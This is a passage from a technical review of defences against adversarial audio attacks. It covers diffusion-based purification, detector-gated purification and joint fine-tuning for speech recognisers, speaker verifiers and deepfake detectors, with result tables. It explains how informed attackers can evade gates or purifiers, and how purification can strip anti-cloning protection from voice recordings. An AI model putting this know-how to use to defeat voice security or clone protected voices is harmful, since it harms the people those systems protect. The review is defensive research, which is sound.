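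An ordinary denoiser does much worse. Wu and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a network for separating speech from other sounds, to turn adversarial recordings back into clean ones. Accuracy was 98% on clean recordings but fell to 1% under an attack of seventy PGD steps through the complete system. Learning to undo one set of perturbations had not prepared the denoiser for new ones. Further training against attacks on the complete system raised robust accuracy to 41% and lowered clean accuracy to 90%.

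### Waveform or spectrogram

A defender could also purify the spectrogram, using a diffusion model built for images. Wu and colleagues trained such a model on mel spectrograms of the digits and compared it with DiffWave:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | L∞, 10 steps | L∞, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (DiffWave) | 97% | 89% | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| Spectrogram | 99% | 92% | 71% | 74% | 49% |

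The spectrogram model does slightly better than DiffWave on clean recordings and against the short L∞ attack, but scores 35 points lower against the long L2 attack. Wu and colleagues suspect that the spectrogram holds too little information, because computing it discards part of the waveform.

Another possible reason is that an attacker constrained by the L2 norm can concentrate the perturbation in quiet passages, where a logarithmic spectrogram is most sensitive. Equally strong noise across the spectrogram may be too weak to cover the resulting change, whereas noise added to the waveform is much louder than the speech in those passages, so it covers the perturbation.

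The longer attack also kept improving against the spectrogram model, while its success against DiffWave levelled off early. This could mean that DiffWave is the stronger defence, or that gradients through DiffWave are less useful to the attacker. The same uncertainty applies to the adaptive tests on speaker verification.

### Purifying whole sentences

Kühne and colleagues used DiffWave to purify 900 sentences from Common Voice. They attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method and did not include the purifier in the attack. For sentences of six to seven seconds, the attack's target transcription was a request for a table at a seafood restaurant. The table gives their results for these sentences, with character errors measured against what the speaker said.

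| Steps | Recordings transcribed as the target | Character errors, clean | Character errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% | 13.9% | 75.3% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 26.0% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 52.5% | 55.6% |

Kühne and colleagues conclude that two diffusion steps "completely defend" against the attack, which is true in the sense that the attacker never obtained the exact target sentence. But 60% of the characters are still wrong, so the user's command is lost too. Even without an attack, the two steps raise the character error rate from 14% to 35%.

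The mismatch between the model and the task probably explains much of this damage. The downloaded DiffWave model was trained on one-second recordings of single digits, which don't resemble long sentences. A model trained on sentences might do much better. The study has no test with noise alone, so it doesn't show whether the denoising repaired some of the damage from the noise or added to it.

Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier as a detector, comparing transcripts before and after two purification steps, as WaveGuard does with its own transformations. It caught 94% to 98% of the attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.92. On the same kind of attack and the same dataset, WaveGuard's mel inversion reached an AUC of at least 0.99 without a diffusion model, though on only 100 recordings.

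WavePurifier purifies spectrograms of whole sentences. It uses an image diffusion model fine-tuned on clean speech and cuts each spectrogram into square pieces of the size the model accepts. It purifies some frequency bands more than others, because removing a perturbation may take more noise in one band than in another. The system then joins the pieces, reconstructs the waveform using the phases of the input recording, and applies an extra denoiser.

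Guo and colleagues tried 140 settings on each of three attacks, using two speech recognisers and four commercial transcription services. They report lower character and word error rates than seven earlier defences. They assume the attacker can choose among several methods and recognisers but does not have the purifier. An attacker who had it could exploit the phases, which come straight from the adversarial recording.

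### Diffusion for speaker verification

In speaker verification, the purifier has to preserve the voice as well as the words. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (2023) introduces DAP, a purifier built for this purpose. DAP uses DiffWave's architecture but also receives a spectrogram of the recording as a guide. Bai, Zhang and Li trained it on adversarial examples and tested it after 1,000 and after 80,000 training iterations, against attackers who did not know about the defence. The attacks included BIM, an iterative L∞ attack much like PGD, and PGD with the L2 norm.

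| Defence | Clean EER | EER, PGD | EER, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 91.68% | 92.13% |
| Noise, σ = 0.005 | 1.55% | 5.61% | 2.90% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.28% | 3.73% | 2.48% |
| DAP, 1,000 iterations | 2.51% | 3.34% | 2.32% |
| DAP, 80,000 iterations | 1.25% | 7.09% | 2.07% |

The briefly trained version's results are hard to distinguish from those of plain noise at σ = 0.01, because the test had only 1,000 trials. More training halved the clean EER but doubled the EER under PGD. Reconstructing the voice more faithfully seems to have preserved more of the perturbation too.

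DAP's clear advantage over noise is in sound quality. Purified adversarial recordings scored 3.12 on wideband PESQ, a standard quality measure with a maximum of about 4.6, while noisy ones scored 1.56. Five people listened to 50 purified samples and heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

DAP performed much worse in a later test. Bai and colleagues retrained it for their 2026 study and attacked the ECAPA-TDNN verifier with 50 steps of MI-FGSM, again without targeting the purifier. The EER was 28.15% with DAP, 3.85% with AudioPure and 3.80% with plain noise. The 2026 study describes DAP as denoising the attacked recording directly, whereas the 2023 paper describes adding noise first. If the 2026 description is right, DAP lacks the step that masks the perturbation with noise.

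### Noise without denoising

Bai and colleagues then compared two versions of AudioPure, one that added the noise and removed it again and one that only added it. They used AudioPure's published model with the same 50-step attack, which raises the EER of the undefended verifier from 1.25% to 69.35%.

| Steps | Clean EER, noise only | Clean EER, full AudioPure | Attacked EER, noise only | Attacked EER, full AudioPure |
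|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80% | 2.90% | 4.05% | 3.85% |
| 2 | 4.15% | 4.35% | 4.90% | 4.70% |
| 3 | 5.70% | 6.40% | 5.95% | 7.00% |

Denoising at one step lowers the EER under attack by 0.2 points, or about four errors of each kind in a test with 2,000 genuine and 2,000 false claims. Denoising at three steps makes the result worse, with or without an attack. Scaling the recording by √ᾱₙ without adding noise left the EER at 69.35%, as expected when the perturbation keeps nearly all of its size.

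Bai and colleagues conclude that the injected noise is the main source of robustness. Their measurements of sound quality support this for one-step purification, where the denoiser left the recordings about as noisy as they were before denoising. Recordings purified by AudioPure had a PESQ of 1.442, compared with 1.437 for recordings with only noise added at σ = 0.01, and other measures were just as close.

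The formula for the last step may explain this result. Because β̃₁ equals β₁, the step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same amount as the first noising step. If the code follows the formula, one-step AudioPure ends by adding new noise in place of whatever it removed. The model was also trained on spoken digits, while Bai and colleagues used it on interviews from YouTube, so the test is weaker evidence about a denoiser trained on suitable speech.

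These findings led them to propose the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), a purifier that needs no denoiser. PnP uses a network to predict a noise signal for each recording, then mixes that signal with random noise. They train the network with a frozen verifier on pairs of clean and adversarial recordings, to keep the purified voice similar to the clean one. PnP-Diff weights speech and noise as a diffusion model does, while PnP-Gaussian simply adds the noise.

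### An attacker who knows the purifier

The comparison changes when the attacker computes gradients through the purifier and verifier together. Bai and colleagues report these EERs for 50 steps of MI-FGSM:

| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Diff | 4.45% | 11.15% |
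| PnP-Diff, then AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35% | 11.95% |
| PnP-Diff, then a denoiser trained for it | 5.45% | 20.60% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% |

Plain noise and AudioPure protect the classifier equally well against an attacker who ignores the defense, but the attack that accounts for the defense does four times as much damage with plain noise as with AudioPure. Either AudioPure's denoiser makes the system more robust, or it makes useful gradients harder to obtain, in which case a better attack would succeed.

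The other rows are evidence against the first explanation. Adding AudioPure's denoiser to PnP-Diff did not help, and adding one trained on PnP's own noise nearly doubled the EER under the informed attack, even though it raised the PESQ of purified recordings from 1.61 to 3.59. A denoiser that restores the recording more faithfully may also restore more of the perturbation, as in DAP's longer training. The table does not prove that gradients are the problem, though, because PnP-Gaussian also puts a deep network between the input and the classifier, and its EER is the highest of all.

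Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging the attack over many draws of the noise, as EOT requires. Their attack, MI-FGSM, may partly make up for this. In their setting, it adds each new gradient to the sum of all earlier ones without decay, so by the last step it has combined 50 gradients. If every step drew new noise, this sum works as a rough average over the draws, although the recording also changed between steps. AudioPure draws noise at least twice per run, so a single gradient is probably less reliable for it than for plain noise.

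The figure for plain noise is also uncertain. When Bai and colleagues gave the verifier the same adversarial recordings without the noise, the EER dropped from 41.60% to 2.40%, although a perturbation that works under many different draws of noise would often work without noise too. The attack and the test may have used the same random draws, in which case the EER with fresh noise would be lower than 41.60%. The verifier may also rely on different features in noisy speech.

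Wu and colleagues averaged over random draws when they attacked AudioPure on digits, and using more draws hardly changed AudioPure's accuracy. They computed gradients by the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate recordings instead of storing them. It reconstructs them by running the denoising equation in the opposite direction. The result is exact for infinitely small steps, but AudioPure takes three large ones, so the reconstructed recordings can differ from the real ones and the gradients can be wrong.

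The results suggest that the attack was weaker than it could have been. With five purification steps, clean accuracy is 96%, and accuracy under attack is 84%, 83% and 84% at budgets of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. If the smallest budget causes errors on another 12% of recordings, a budget four times as large should cause more. A success rate that stops rising as the budget grows is a common sign that the attack's optimization is stuck, and ten PGD steps may have been too few.

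The second pattern involves FAKEBOB, the query attack, which needs no gradients. AudioPure kept 86% accuracy against it, only two points above the best white-box result, while the gap was about 20 points for the undefended and adversarially trained classifiers. Full access to the model normally helps an attacker a great deal, but it hardly helped against AudioPure.

Neither pattern is conclusive, but stronger tests would be easy to run. The adjoint method was designed for purifiers with many steps, whose intermediate results don't fit in memory. With three steps on a one-second recording, an attacker can store or recompute everything and obtain exact gradients. One-step AudioPure allows an even simpler test. Its output is almost as noisy as its input with plain noise added, so an attacker could make adversarial examples against a defence that only adds plain noise and submit them to AudioPure.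 If many of them worked, the 10.40% would be due more to the attack used than to the defence.

### What happened with images

Diffusion purification began with images, where *DiffHammer* (2024) calls its reliability into question. The paper describes an attack that reduces the gradient problems and becomes effective within 10 to 30 iterations, outperforming earlier methods. PixelDefend, an older image purifier, also lost most of its reported robustness when attacked with BPDA.

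*DiffHammer* also examines attackers who submit the same input repeatedly. A purifier that draws new noise each time may stop an adversarial recording once and let it through on the next attempt, so repeated attempts help the attacker, as they do against a detector. Audio studies commonly test each recording only once, which does not measure this risk.

The audio tests described so far do not match the image attacks. Wu and colleagues relied on the adjoint method, and Bai and colleagues tested one gradient attack without reporting an average over draws. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran two further adaptive tests on audio purifiers, citing image studies on vanishing and exploding gradients. One reused the adjoint method. The other combined BPDA with averages over up to 15 draws, but replaced the whole purifier with the identity function when computing gradients. Joshi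 and colleagues had found with their vocoder that this substitution can be very misleading for a network that generates new audio. AudioPure's 84% is therefore best read as an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

### Computing time

A diffusion purifier's running time depends mostly on the number of denoising steps, because each step runs a network over the complete waveform. Adding noise takes almost no time. The table gives real-time factors for complete systems, including the verifier or classifier.

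| Defence | Measured by | Graphics card | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | Bai and colleagues | L40S | 0.006 |
| PnP-Diff | Bai and colleagues | L40S | 0.014 |
| AudioPure, one step | Bai and colleagues | L40S | 0.050 |
| DAP | Bai and colleagues | L40S | 0.072 |
| AudioPure, three steps | Bai and colleagues | L40S | 0.132 |
| AudioPure, three steps | Bai and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 0.212 |
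| AudioPure, three steps | Wu and colleagues | RTX 3090 | about 1.0 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of almost five for the same method on the same type of graphics card. Wu and colleagues timed one-second recordings, so fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the processing time, and their solver may also be slower. Even with a single purification step, they needed 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.10 seconds without purification. On a cheaper card, Kühne and colleagues needed 1.67 seconds for one step on a sentence of six to seven seconds, or about 0.26 seconds per second of audio.

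A real-time factor of 0.05 is easily fast enough on a server. If a voice assistant waits for the user to finish speaking, purification would delay its response to a two-second command by a tenth of a second. However, these figures all come from graphics cards that use far more power than a phone or a smart speaker can supply. A variant of AudioPure that chooses the number of steps for each recording had a factor of 1.085, which is slower than real time even on the L40S.

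### Purifying protected voices

Purification can also remove perturbations that people use to protect themselves. Some tools add a faint perturbation to a speaker's recordings before publication so that voice-cloning software produces a poor copy. Someone who wants to clone the voice can purify the recordings first.

Fan and colleagues tested three such tools with six voice-cloning systems. A speaker verifier accepted only about 10% of the clones made from protected recordings. The verifier accepted 60% when AudioPure had cleaned the recordings first and 42% when WavePurifier had, which again favours purifying the waveform. Fan and colleagues then added a second diffusion model that uses the sequence of speech sounds to repair distortions left by the first, which raised the acceptance rate to 71%.

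Protecting a recording with an adversarial perturbation is harder than attacking a classifier with one. An attacker can study a deployed purifier and adapt the perturbation to it, but a protector has to publish the recording first, and anyone who keeps a copy can try every purifier that appears later.

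## Defences that combine the families

Purifying every recording damages the clean ones, and rejecting suspicious recordings leaves some users without an answer. A combined system can purify only the recordings that a detector flags, so most ordinary recordings reach the classifier unaltered and suspicious ones still get an answer. False alarms also do less harm. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would turn away one legitimate customer in twenty if it rejected the recordings it flagged, but the classifier will usually still recognise a customer whose recording has been purified.

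Against an informed attacker, the benefit of combining defences depends on how they are connected. Some designs let the attacker bypass the stronger defence.

### Why deepfake detection is a hard case

Kayhan and Yan designed their combined defence, detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), for deepfake detectors. Any cleaning can erase the faint traces of synthesis that these detectors need. A diffusion model trained only on genuine speech could also replace those traces with features of genuine speech, which would help the attacker. Kayhan and Yan therefore fine-tuned their diffusion model on 55,001 spectrogram pieces from both genuine and fake recordings.

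Simple cleaning can also increase a detector's error. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, the undefended detector RawGAT-ST has an EER of 20.70%. A low-pass filter raises this to 23.66%, downsampling to 33.51% and added noise to 37.92%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the right noise level for purifying images also varies from one input to the next. After purification at the usual level, a classifier misclassified a dog as a frog, but it classified the image correctly when the purifier added less noise. Other images needed more noise than usual. Their method uses a model of clean images to measure how unusual each input is, and adds more noise to the unusual ones. They report better clean and robust accuracy.

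Bai and colleagues tried this method with AudioPure on speaker verification and found no improvement. The clean EER was 2.95%, compared with 2.90% for one fixed step, and the average EER was slightly higher under all three gradient attacks. One step of AudioPure does little damage, which left little room for improvement. Adjusting the strength should help more in deepfake detection, where strong cleaning does a lot of damage.

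### Probe, gate and purify

DGAP processes each recording v in three steps:

1. **Probe.** It purifies the recording lightly and computes the score gap d(v) = s(v) − s(v_light), where s is the detector's "genuine" score and v_light the purified copy.
2. **Gate.** It compares the gap with a threshold η = μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on clean recordings, and γ sets how cautious the gate is.
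3. **Purify.** If the gap exceeds η, it purifies the original recording strongly and gives the result to the detector. Otherwise the detector's score for the original stands.

The probe relies on the same score shift as the purifier-based detectors for speaker verification. Purification should move the score of an attacked fake back towards "fake". It should hardly change the score of a clean recording, genuine or fake, because the recording already resembles the diffusion model's training data.

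The purifier works on the magnitudes of a spectrogram and has 1,000 noise levels. The strong level is 280 for the detector AASIST, 300 for RawGAT-ST and 160 for Res-TSSDNet. The published running times imply probe levels of 40, 60 and 60, respectively. If the model uses the usual noise schedule for 1,000 levels, level 40 would keep 99% of the spectrogram's amplitude and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Level 280 would keep 67% and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.74, enough to hide most fine detail.

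The gate reacts only when light purification lowers the "genuine" score. An attacker who wants a genuine recording rejected as fake would push the score down, and purification would tend to raise it again. The gap would then be negative, so DGAP would leave the recording unchanged. Kayhan and Yan consider only attacks meant to pass fakes off as genuine.

### Results when the attacker ignores the gate

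Kayhan and Yan tested DGAP on 600 fakes from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and synthetic speech, paired with 600 genuine recordings. They ran three white-box attacks on each of three detectors but did not include the defence in the attacks. The table gives EERs in percent. The last column is their overall measure, the clean EER plus the average of the three EERs under attack. Uniform diffusion applies the same purifier at one level to every recording.

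| Detector | Defence | Clean | L∞ PGD | L2 PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 1.17 | 61.92 | 49.42 | 46.50 | 53.78 |
| AASIST | Quantisation | 4.08 | 4.08 | 5.42 | 7.00 | 9.58 |
| AASIST | Uniform diffusion | 4.11 | 9.17 | 10.42 | 5.75 | 12.56 |
| AASIST | DGAP | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 | 5.61 |
| RawGAT-ST | None | 1.25 | 21.04 | 26.47 | 20.70 | 23.99 |
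| RawGAT-ST | Quantisation | 2.17 | 9.16 | 19.26 | 15.35 | 16.76 |
| RawGAT-ST | Uniform diffusion | 3.17 | 9.25 | 12.04 | 2.97 | 11.26 |
| RawGAT-ST | DGAP | 1.67 | 4.33 | 4.58 | 1.61 | 5.18 |
| Res-TSSDNet | None | 2.17 | 57.49 | 50.08 | 38.47 | 50.85 |
| Res-TSSDNet | Quantisation | 8.33 | 17.43 | 12.71 | 54.29 | 36.48 |
| Res-TSSDNet | Uniform diffusion | 4.50 | 26.26 | 21.46 | 27.86 | 29.69 |
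| Res-TSSDNet | DGAP | 2.83 | 19.37 | 15.68 | 21.40 | 21.65 |

DGAP more than halves the sum for uniform diffusion on the first two detectors and cuts it by about a quarter on Res-TSSDNet. A separate experiment with AASIST on development recordings helps to explain why. Under the L∞ attack, purifying every recording at level 280 gave an EER of 24.40%, while purifying only the flagged ones at that level gave 9.30%. Gating can't have cleaned the attacked recordings any better, because it purifies the flagged ones in the same way and leaves the missed ones untouched. Nearly all of the gain must come from genuine recordings, which keep their high scores when they aren't purified and are therefore easier to tell from fakes.

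On Res-TSSDNet, the purifier is a weak point. The gate flags 90% of the adversarial recordings, but the average EER under attack is still 18.8%. Even if the detector accepted every fake that the gate missed, almost half of the fakes it accepted would be ones that DGAP had flagged and purified. The gate also flags 23.9% of clean recordings on this detector, compared with 5.1% on AASIST and 2.1% on RawGAT-ST. Rejecting that many clean recordings would make the detector useless, but DGAP purifies them instead, and the clean EER rises by only 0.66 points.

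The results may somewhat overstate how well DGAP works. Kayhan and Yan chose its settings using the same three attacks on other recordings, so it may do worse against a different attack, although they tuned uniform diffusion the same way. They also report only EERs for the defended detectors, not how many attacks succeed at the detector's original threshold.

DGAP is too slow for live calls. On an RTX A6000 graphics card, it averages 8 to 15 seconds for a clean recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an adversarial one, while ASVspoof recordings typically last only a few seconds. At the same speed, uniform purification at level 160 would take about 24 seconds for every recording. The gate therefore saves time on ordinary traffic, but an attacker could slow the service by sending recordings that trigger strong purification.

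### An attacker who knows about the gate

An informed attacker can let the gate flag the recording and try to fool the detector after strong purification, or can evade the gate. Evading it takes a perturbation δ that satisfies

s(v + δ) ≥ τ and d(v + δ) ≤ η

where τ is the detector's threshold. The perturbation must survive light purification, but it never meets the strong purifier. The attacker needs only the easier of the two routes, so a better strong purifier can't make DGAP more robust than its gate.

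Kayhan and Yan tested this with an L∞ attack on two of the detectors, using BPDA with the identity function as the substitute gradient. The gate flagged 33.3% of adversarial recordings on AASIST and 34.2% on RawGAT-ST, down from over 90%. Many score gaps were just below the threshold. The table gives the resulting EERs in percent.

| Defence | AASIST, clean | AASIST, attacked | AASIST, sum | RawGAT-ST, clean | RawGAT-ST, attacked | RawGAT-ST, sum |
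|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 64.17 | 64.17 | 0.83 | 23.33 | 24.17 |
| Quantisation | 3.33 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 0.83 | 20.00 | 20.83 |
| Band-pass filter | 1.67 | 23.33 | 25.00 | 1.67 | 14.17 | 15.83 |
| Uniform diffusion | 2.50 | 26.67 | 29.17 | 4.17 | 14.17 | 18.33 |
| DGAP | 0.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 0.83 | 13.33 | 14.17 |

DGAP leads on RawGAT-ST, but quantisation (simple rounding) beats it on AASIST. Neither ranking is secure, because the test used only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. One recording of each kind shifts an EER by 0.83 points, which is DGAP's whole lead over the band-pass filter in each column for RawGAT-ST. Most of DGAP's lead over uniform diffusion on RawGAT-ST comes from clean recordings. On AASIST, an EER of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, roughly the size of quantisation's advantage under attack.

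The attack was also weak. The identity function is probably a poor substitute for a diffusion model that rebuilds much of the spectrogram, as it was for the vocoder in the speaker identification tests. It approximates rounding better, so the attack may have tested quantisation more severely. The attacker also can't use the identity gradient to narrow the score gap. Most of the adversarial recordings evaded the gate anyway, and an attack with an explicit penalty on the gap might do better.

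Kayhan and Yan ran the attack for only 20 steps, averaging 8 random draws at each, whereas they had used 100 steps against the undefended RawGAT-ST. They kept the test short because every draw runs the whole defence. With AASIST, their timings imply that the attack takes at least 16 minutes per recording, and over two hours if the gate flags every copy. That is slow for a study with hundreds of recordings, but a fraudster with one valuable fake could run the attack for days.

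Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws could weaken DGAP further, and suggest varying the probe level at random or using several levels. Similar randomness did not protect Yang and colleagues' temporal dependency detector.

### A trained discriminator before the purifier

*Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents defences for systems that imitate a voice from a short sample. A speaker encoder turns the sample into an embedding, and a synthesiser reads out text in the voice the embedding represents. An attacker can perturb their own recording so that its embedding resembles another person's, which makes the system speak in that person's voice.

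The defence purifies recordings with DiffWave. Because this damages normal speech, Li and colleagues put a discriminator, a neural network that separates clean from adversarial recordings, before the purifier. The table gives their results for one of two synthesis systems against two attacks, PGD and a variant that uses the Adam optimiser. An attack succeeds if the embedding is closest to the target speaker's, and the defence succeeds if it is closest to the original speaker's.

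| Defence | Attack succeeds, Adam | Attack succeeds, PGD | Defence succeeds, Adam | Defence succeeds, PGD | Clean EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.96% |
| Adversarial training, Adam | 9.7% | 37.9% | 90.4% | 62.2% | 2.35% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 1.6% | 4.0% | 98.4% | 96.0% | 4.63% |
| Purification | 0.4% | 2.3% | 91.4% | 84.0% | 0.96% |

Purification stops slightly more attacks than adversarial training with PGD but recovers the original speaker less often. Under PGD, nearly 14% of purified recordings end up closest to a third person. Adversarial training raises the clean EER almost fivefold. With purification, the clean EER is exactly the same as the undefended encoder's, so either the discriminator passed every clean recording unchanged or the EER test did not include the purifier.

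The discriminator recognised 100% of adversarial examples from the attacks it had trained on. Li and colleagues give no false alarm rate and leave other attacks to future work. The perturbations were also loud, with a limit of 5% of each recording's peak (26 dB below it), which is louder than the level that Hussain and colleagues found perceptible. Quieter perturbations would probably be harder to recognise.

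The attacks targeted only the speaker encoder. An informed attacker would look for a perturbation that fools the encoder and also makes the discriminator classify the recording as clean, so that it never reaches DiffWave. This is probably easier than evading DGAP's gate, which a perturbation can pass only if it survives light purification. The discriminator is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and it was not adversarially trained. The attacker again has to beat only one of the two defences, probably the weaker one in this case.

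### Training a purifier and a recogniser together

A purifier can also sit in front of an adversarially trained model, with no gate between them. If the developer doesn't train the two together, one may weaken the other. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) added filters to adversarially trained detectors of synthetic speech in *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*. Adversarial training alone raised one detector's accuracy under attack from 48.32% to 92.40%. A mean filter then raised it to 93.76%, but a Gaussian filter lowered it to 83.72%. These attacks were computed without the filters, so the mean filter's small gain might disappear against an attacker who includes them in the gradient.

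Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, treated the purifier and the model as one network. They first trained a denoiser, g, on stored adversarial examples. They then placed it before a speech recogniser, f, and continued with

minimise over θ and φ the average of [ max L( f_θ(g_φ(x + δ)), y ) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

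where θ and φ are the weights of the recogniser and the denoiser. For each batch, they attacked the complete system with seven PGD steps and updated the weights to resist the result. In a second version, they froze the recogniser and updated only the denoiser.

The table gives word error rates on 100 audiobook recordings at an L∞ budget of 0.01, or about 328 units on the 16-bit scale. Every attack went through the complete system. The last column compares the output with the attacker's phrase, so a higher error rate is better for the defender. All four defences also add faint random noise.

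| System | Clean | 7 PGD steps | 500 PGD steps | Errors against the attacker's phrase, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Denoiser, no joint training | 4.6% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Recogniser fine-tuned alone | 5.0% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Both fine-tuned together | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.7% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

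As in the AudioPure study, the denoiser barely helps against the long attack until it is trained on attacks against the complete system. With the recogniser frozen, almost none of the attacker's chosen phrase appears in the transcript, but a quarter of the user's words are still transcribed wrongly.

Surprisingly, the frozen version does best even though it has fewer weights to adjust. Updating both networks may have fitted them too closely to the seven-step attack. But the frozen version may have misleading gradients, because at a much louder budget of 0.1, a single-step attack causes a word error rate of 90.1% and the seven-step attack only 65.3%. This gap may be harmless, since both attacks aim at a particular phrase rather than at the most errors, and the single step moves nearly every sample by the full budget. An attack that needs no gradients would help settle whether the gradients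 are misleading.

In this design, every recording passes through both the denoiser and the recogniser, so an attacker cannot bypass either. The attacker still needs only one perturbation that fools the combined network. The protection comes from training the two together, which ties the denoiser to one recogniser. The version with a frozen recogniser does at least suit owners of large pretrained models, who can add the denoiser without changing the model's weights.

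### Making the attacker beat both parts

A speaker verifier could score each recording before and after purification and accept the speaker only if both scores pass. An impostor would then have to fool the verifier with and without the purifier. Bai and colleagues provide some evidence on how hard this is. They made adversarial examples against several purifiers, then tested the same examples on the verifier alone.

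| Purifier under attack | EER with the purifier | EER on the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| PnP-Gaussian | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| AudioPure, one step | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 11.15% | 14.60% |

The examples that defeat PnP-Gaussian have no effect on the bare verifier, which has an EER of 1.25% on clean speech. Requiring the scores with and without purification to both pass would therefore stop most of them. This would help much less with one-step PnP-Diff, where the examples work at least as well without the purifier. It would also cause more false rejections, because genuine speakers would have to pass both checks.

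However, this attack targeted only the purified score. An attacker who knew the rule would target both scores, as Hussain and colleagues did with pairs of transcripts. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested combined image defences this way in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Fooling three detectors at once took hardly more distortion than fooling the strongest one alone, and examples made against one defence often worked against others. A combined defence therefore adds little if the same perturbation can beat both parts. To test this for audio, researchers would need to compare the smallest perturbation that beats each part alone with the smallest that beats both.

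## The three families under the same attacks

Wu and colleagues tested filters, adversarial training and their diffusion purifier, AudioPure, against the same attacks on the same spoken-digit classifier. The attacker knew each defence. The table gives percentage accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.002 and the matching L2 budget of 0.253.

| Defence | Clean | L∞ PGD, 10 steps | L∞ PGD, 100 steps | L2 PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
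|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Five fixed filters | 99–100 | 2–6 | 1 | 0 | 16–24 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure, three steps | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

The filters are no better than having no defence, even against the query attack FAKEBOB. Of the other two defences, AudioPure is only three points ahead after ten PGD steps but thirteen ahead after a hundred.

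AudioPure's lead over adversarial training, 84% to 71%, may be overstated because the two defences were not attacked equally well. The attack on the adversarially trained classifier had exact gradients, while the attack on AudioPure relied on gradients from the adjoint method, which may be wrong. A better attack is therefore more likely to lower AudioPure's result than that of adversarial training.

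The adversarially trained classifier was trained only on L∞ perturbations, and it loses six more points under L2 PGD. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the L2 budget is looser. The drop is much smaller than the 34-point drop in the speaker test by Jati and colleagues, which suggests that the lack of a fixed L2 budget in their test caused a good part of the larger drop.

Under FAKEBOB the order reverses, with adversarial training at 92% accuracy and AudioPure at 86%. Wu and colleagues ran the attack for up to 200 rounds of 200 samples, or 40,000 queries per recording. They also tried a second attack on AudioPure that, like FAKEBOB, doesn't need the model's parameters. It makes adversarial examples on a substitute model trained to copy the defended system's scores. The substitute agreed with the defended system on 98% to 100% of recordings, but its adversarial examples left that system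 94% to 99% accurate, so they did less damage than FAKEBOB's direct queries.

### How far the digit results reach

Wu and colleagues don't state how many recordings they attacked, but 100 is a reasonable guess because all their accuracies are whole percentages and they timed the system on 100 recordings. With 100 recordings, the 13-point lead under L∞ PGD would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, and the 19-point lead under L2 PGD a margin of about 12. Both leads would exceed their margins, the first only narrowly. Adversarial training's six-point lead under FAKEBOB would not, and the difference in clean accuracy would be only three recordings.

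Other tests do support a small loss of clean accuracy from purification. AudioPure lowered it by one to four percentage points on four classifiers that take spectrograms, but did not lower it on one that takes the waveform.

Classifying ten spoken digits is also an easy task. Each recording is a single word about a second long, the ten words sound quite different, and the undefended classifier gets every recording right. When classes are this distinct, a model can become robust without losing much accuracy. The diffusion model also has an advantage, because it was trained on recordings of the same ten digits.

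Adversarial training is less effective on harder tasks. Jati and colleagues used nearly the same training recipe on 251 speakers and reached a robust accuracy of only 43%, compared with 71% on digits. AudioPure's performance also depends on the data, and it did much worse on the set of four keywords.

Some alternatives did much worse on the digits. Jacobian regularisation penalises a classifier during training if small input changes change its outputs, and its best version kept 18% accuracy after seventy PGD steps. DefenseGAN, a purifier developed for images, searches a generative model for the output closest to the input. With a version adapted to audio, the classifier got only 8% of clean recordings right, so a purifier that works well on images may not work on audio.

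### Twenty-two transformations for speaker recognition

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on FAKEBOB, ran a larger comparison on speaker recognition in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They tested 22 ways of altering the input, alone and with adversarial training. Seven smooth, round, filter or add noise to the waveform, seven are standard compression formats, and eight are versions of a new method, feature compression. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, two forms of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and three that need no gradients, including Kenansville, which removes parts of the speech signal instead of adding a perturbation.

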